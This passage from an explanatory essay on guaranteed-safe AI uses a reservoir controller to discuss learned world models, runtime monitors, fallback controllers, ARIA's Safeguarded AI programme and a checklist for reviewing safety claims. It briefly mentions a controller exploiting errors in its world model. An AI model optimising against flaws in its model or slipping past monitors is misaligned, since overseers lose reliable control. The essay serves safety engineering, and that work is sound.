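- The monitor notices an exit. If it misses 2% of exits and a flood follows 8% of successful takeovers, q is about 0.10, counting every missed exit as a flood.
- The fallback works from every state in which it might take over. The engineers can't prove this with the learned model, whose error they haven't limited outside the region. They might use a water balance with the highest inflow that is physically possible.
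- The fallback has the time and the means to act. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give the hypothetical example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and then has too little time to stop. At the dam, a storm that cuts power to the controller might also disable the gates.
- The fallback can keep the reservoir safe until someone restarts the main controller, which may take longer than the four days in the claim.

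The engineers also need a rule for restarting the main controller, because each restart brings another chance of an exit. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes this arrangement as a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, and wants engineers to certify how the three behave together.

### The validity of world models in guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to represent where each of its parts applies and how uncertain it is. They also want people to be able to audit the model or monitor it while the system runs. For world models based on the laws of physics, they suggest that the safety specification also forbid the system from leaving the conditions in which the theories are known to be accurate. The harm-or-exit bound applies the same idea to a learned model.

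They doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both readably and accurately. They propose instead specifying a set of possible behaviours and verifying that the system is safe for each one. For example, the reservoir engineers might know that the farmers' pumps can lower the level by at most 0.08 m a day. They could require every release plan to leave enough water if the farmers pump at full capacity and enough room for a flood if they don't pump at all. The engineers could then publish forecasts without predicting the farmers' reaction, but they would have to reject some plans that would have turned out well.

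Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if AI systems can become powerful enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models are presumably possible. This argument is incomplete, because an agent can succeed without an accurate long forecast by correcting its course often. Even if an accurate model is possible, the engineers still need to prove an ε for the one they have. Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. The engineers have to work out for themselves where a learned model is valid.

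Supporters of the approach also rely on monitoring. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes checking whether new observations fit the world model, and disabling the AI system or switching to a trusted backup if they don't. One commenter on it thought monitoring was an excellent idea but saw no point in it if there really were a guarantee. The commenter also called it "risible" to claim that developers could build models that include every possible outcome and still prove anything useful.

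The objection to monitoring fails for a conditional guarantee, because the harm-or-exit bound holds only inside the region and only while ε is correct, and someone has to check both conditions. A monitor can detect an exit at the next measurement if the gauges work, but it may take much longer to reveal an error in ε. If an event that the model treats as impossible starts to happen on 0.5% of days, the engineers will wait 200 days on average for the first case. During that time, three days of model error can add 0.015 to the chance of failure, which is already over the limit. The objection about useful models is harder to answer without working examples.

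### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest effort described here to produce such examples is the £59m Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Dalrymple launched it to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings, such as balancing an energy grid. The programme has since moved away from physical systems.

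In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. Ammann's revised plan from May 2026 moves the £18m set aside for this work to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. The original plan also aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

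According to ARIA's web page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme, the agency dropped a planned second call for applications that combine software with physical systems, but existing projects will run to completion, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. ARIA is putting £22m into eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. Further teams can receive £2.5m to £3.5m each, and the next deadline is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*.

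The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to physical systems and lists water operations among the possible uses. She has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027. Proofs about software start from code that engineers can read in full, so success with software would be weak evidence that anyone can prove an ε for a learned model of a river.

### Reviewing a claim and noticing when it has lapsed

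A reviewer who receives a claim like the reservoir's can ask:

- Do the engineers name the policies, actions, region, lead time, error allowance, audience and end of validity?
- How did they establish the largest error? A held-out average isn't an answer.
- Did they test the controller that optimises against the model, and how large was its exploitability gap?
- Does the modelled probability include exits, and did they calculate it for the current version of the controller?
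- What does the limit allow over a year?
- Did they check the controller with a model other than the one it plans with? Wang and colleagues note that such a check is worth less if the evaluator isn't sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates.
- If exits don't count as failures, who proved that the fallback works, and with what model?

A strong answer to one question doesn't make up for a missing answer to another. Yu and colleagues similarly advise against letting realistic predictions make up for errors about the effects of actions.

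The engineers should also decide in advance what happens when the claim lapses. At the reservoir, the fallback would take over until they had re-measured the horizon. They should treat the claim as lapsed if any of the following happens:

- Someone retrains the model or changes the controller or its gate limits.
- The reservoir leaves the region more often than the claim allows. If the real chance of failure in three days is at most 0.0085, four or more failures in 100 separate periods have a chance of only about 1%.
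- Measured levels fall outside the predicted range more often than the model predicts.
- New people see the forecasts, or the same people can react faster.
- The physical system changes, as when silt fills part of the reservoir or someone builds a dam upstream.
- A gauge that the monitor needs stops working, or the fallback becomes unavailable.
- The 12 months run out.
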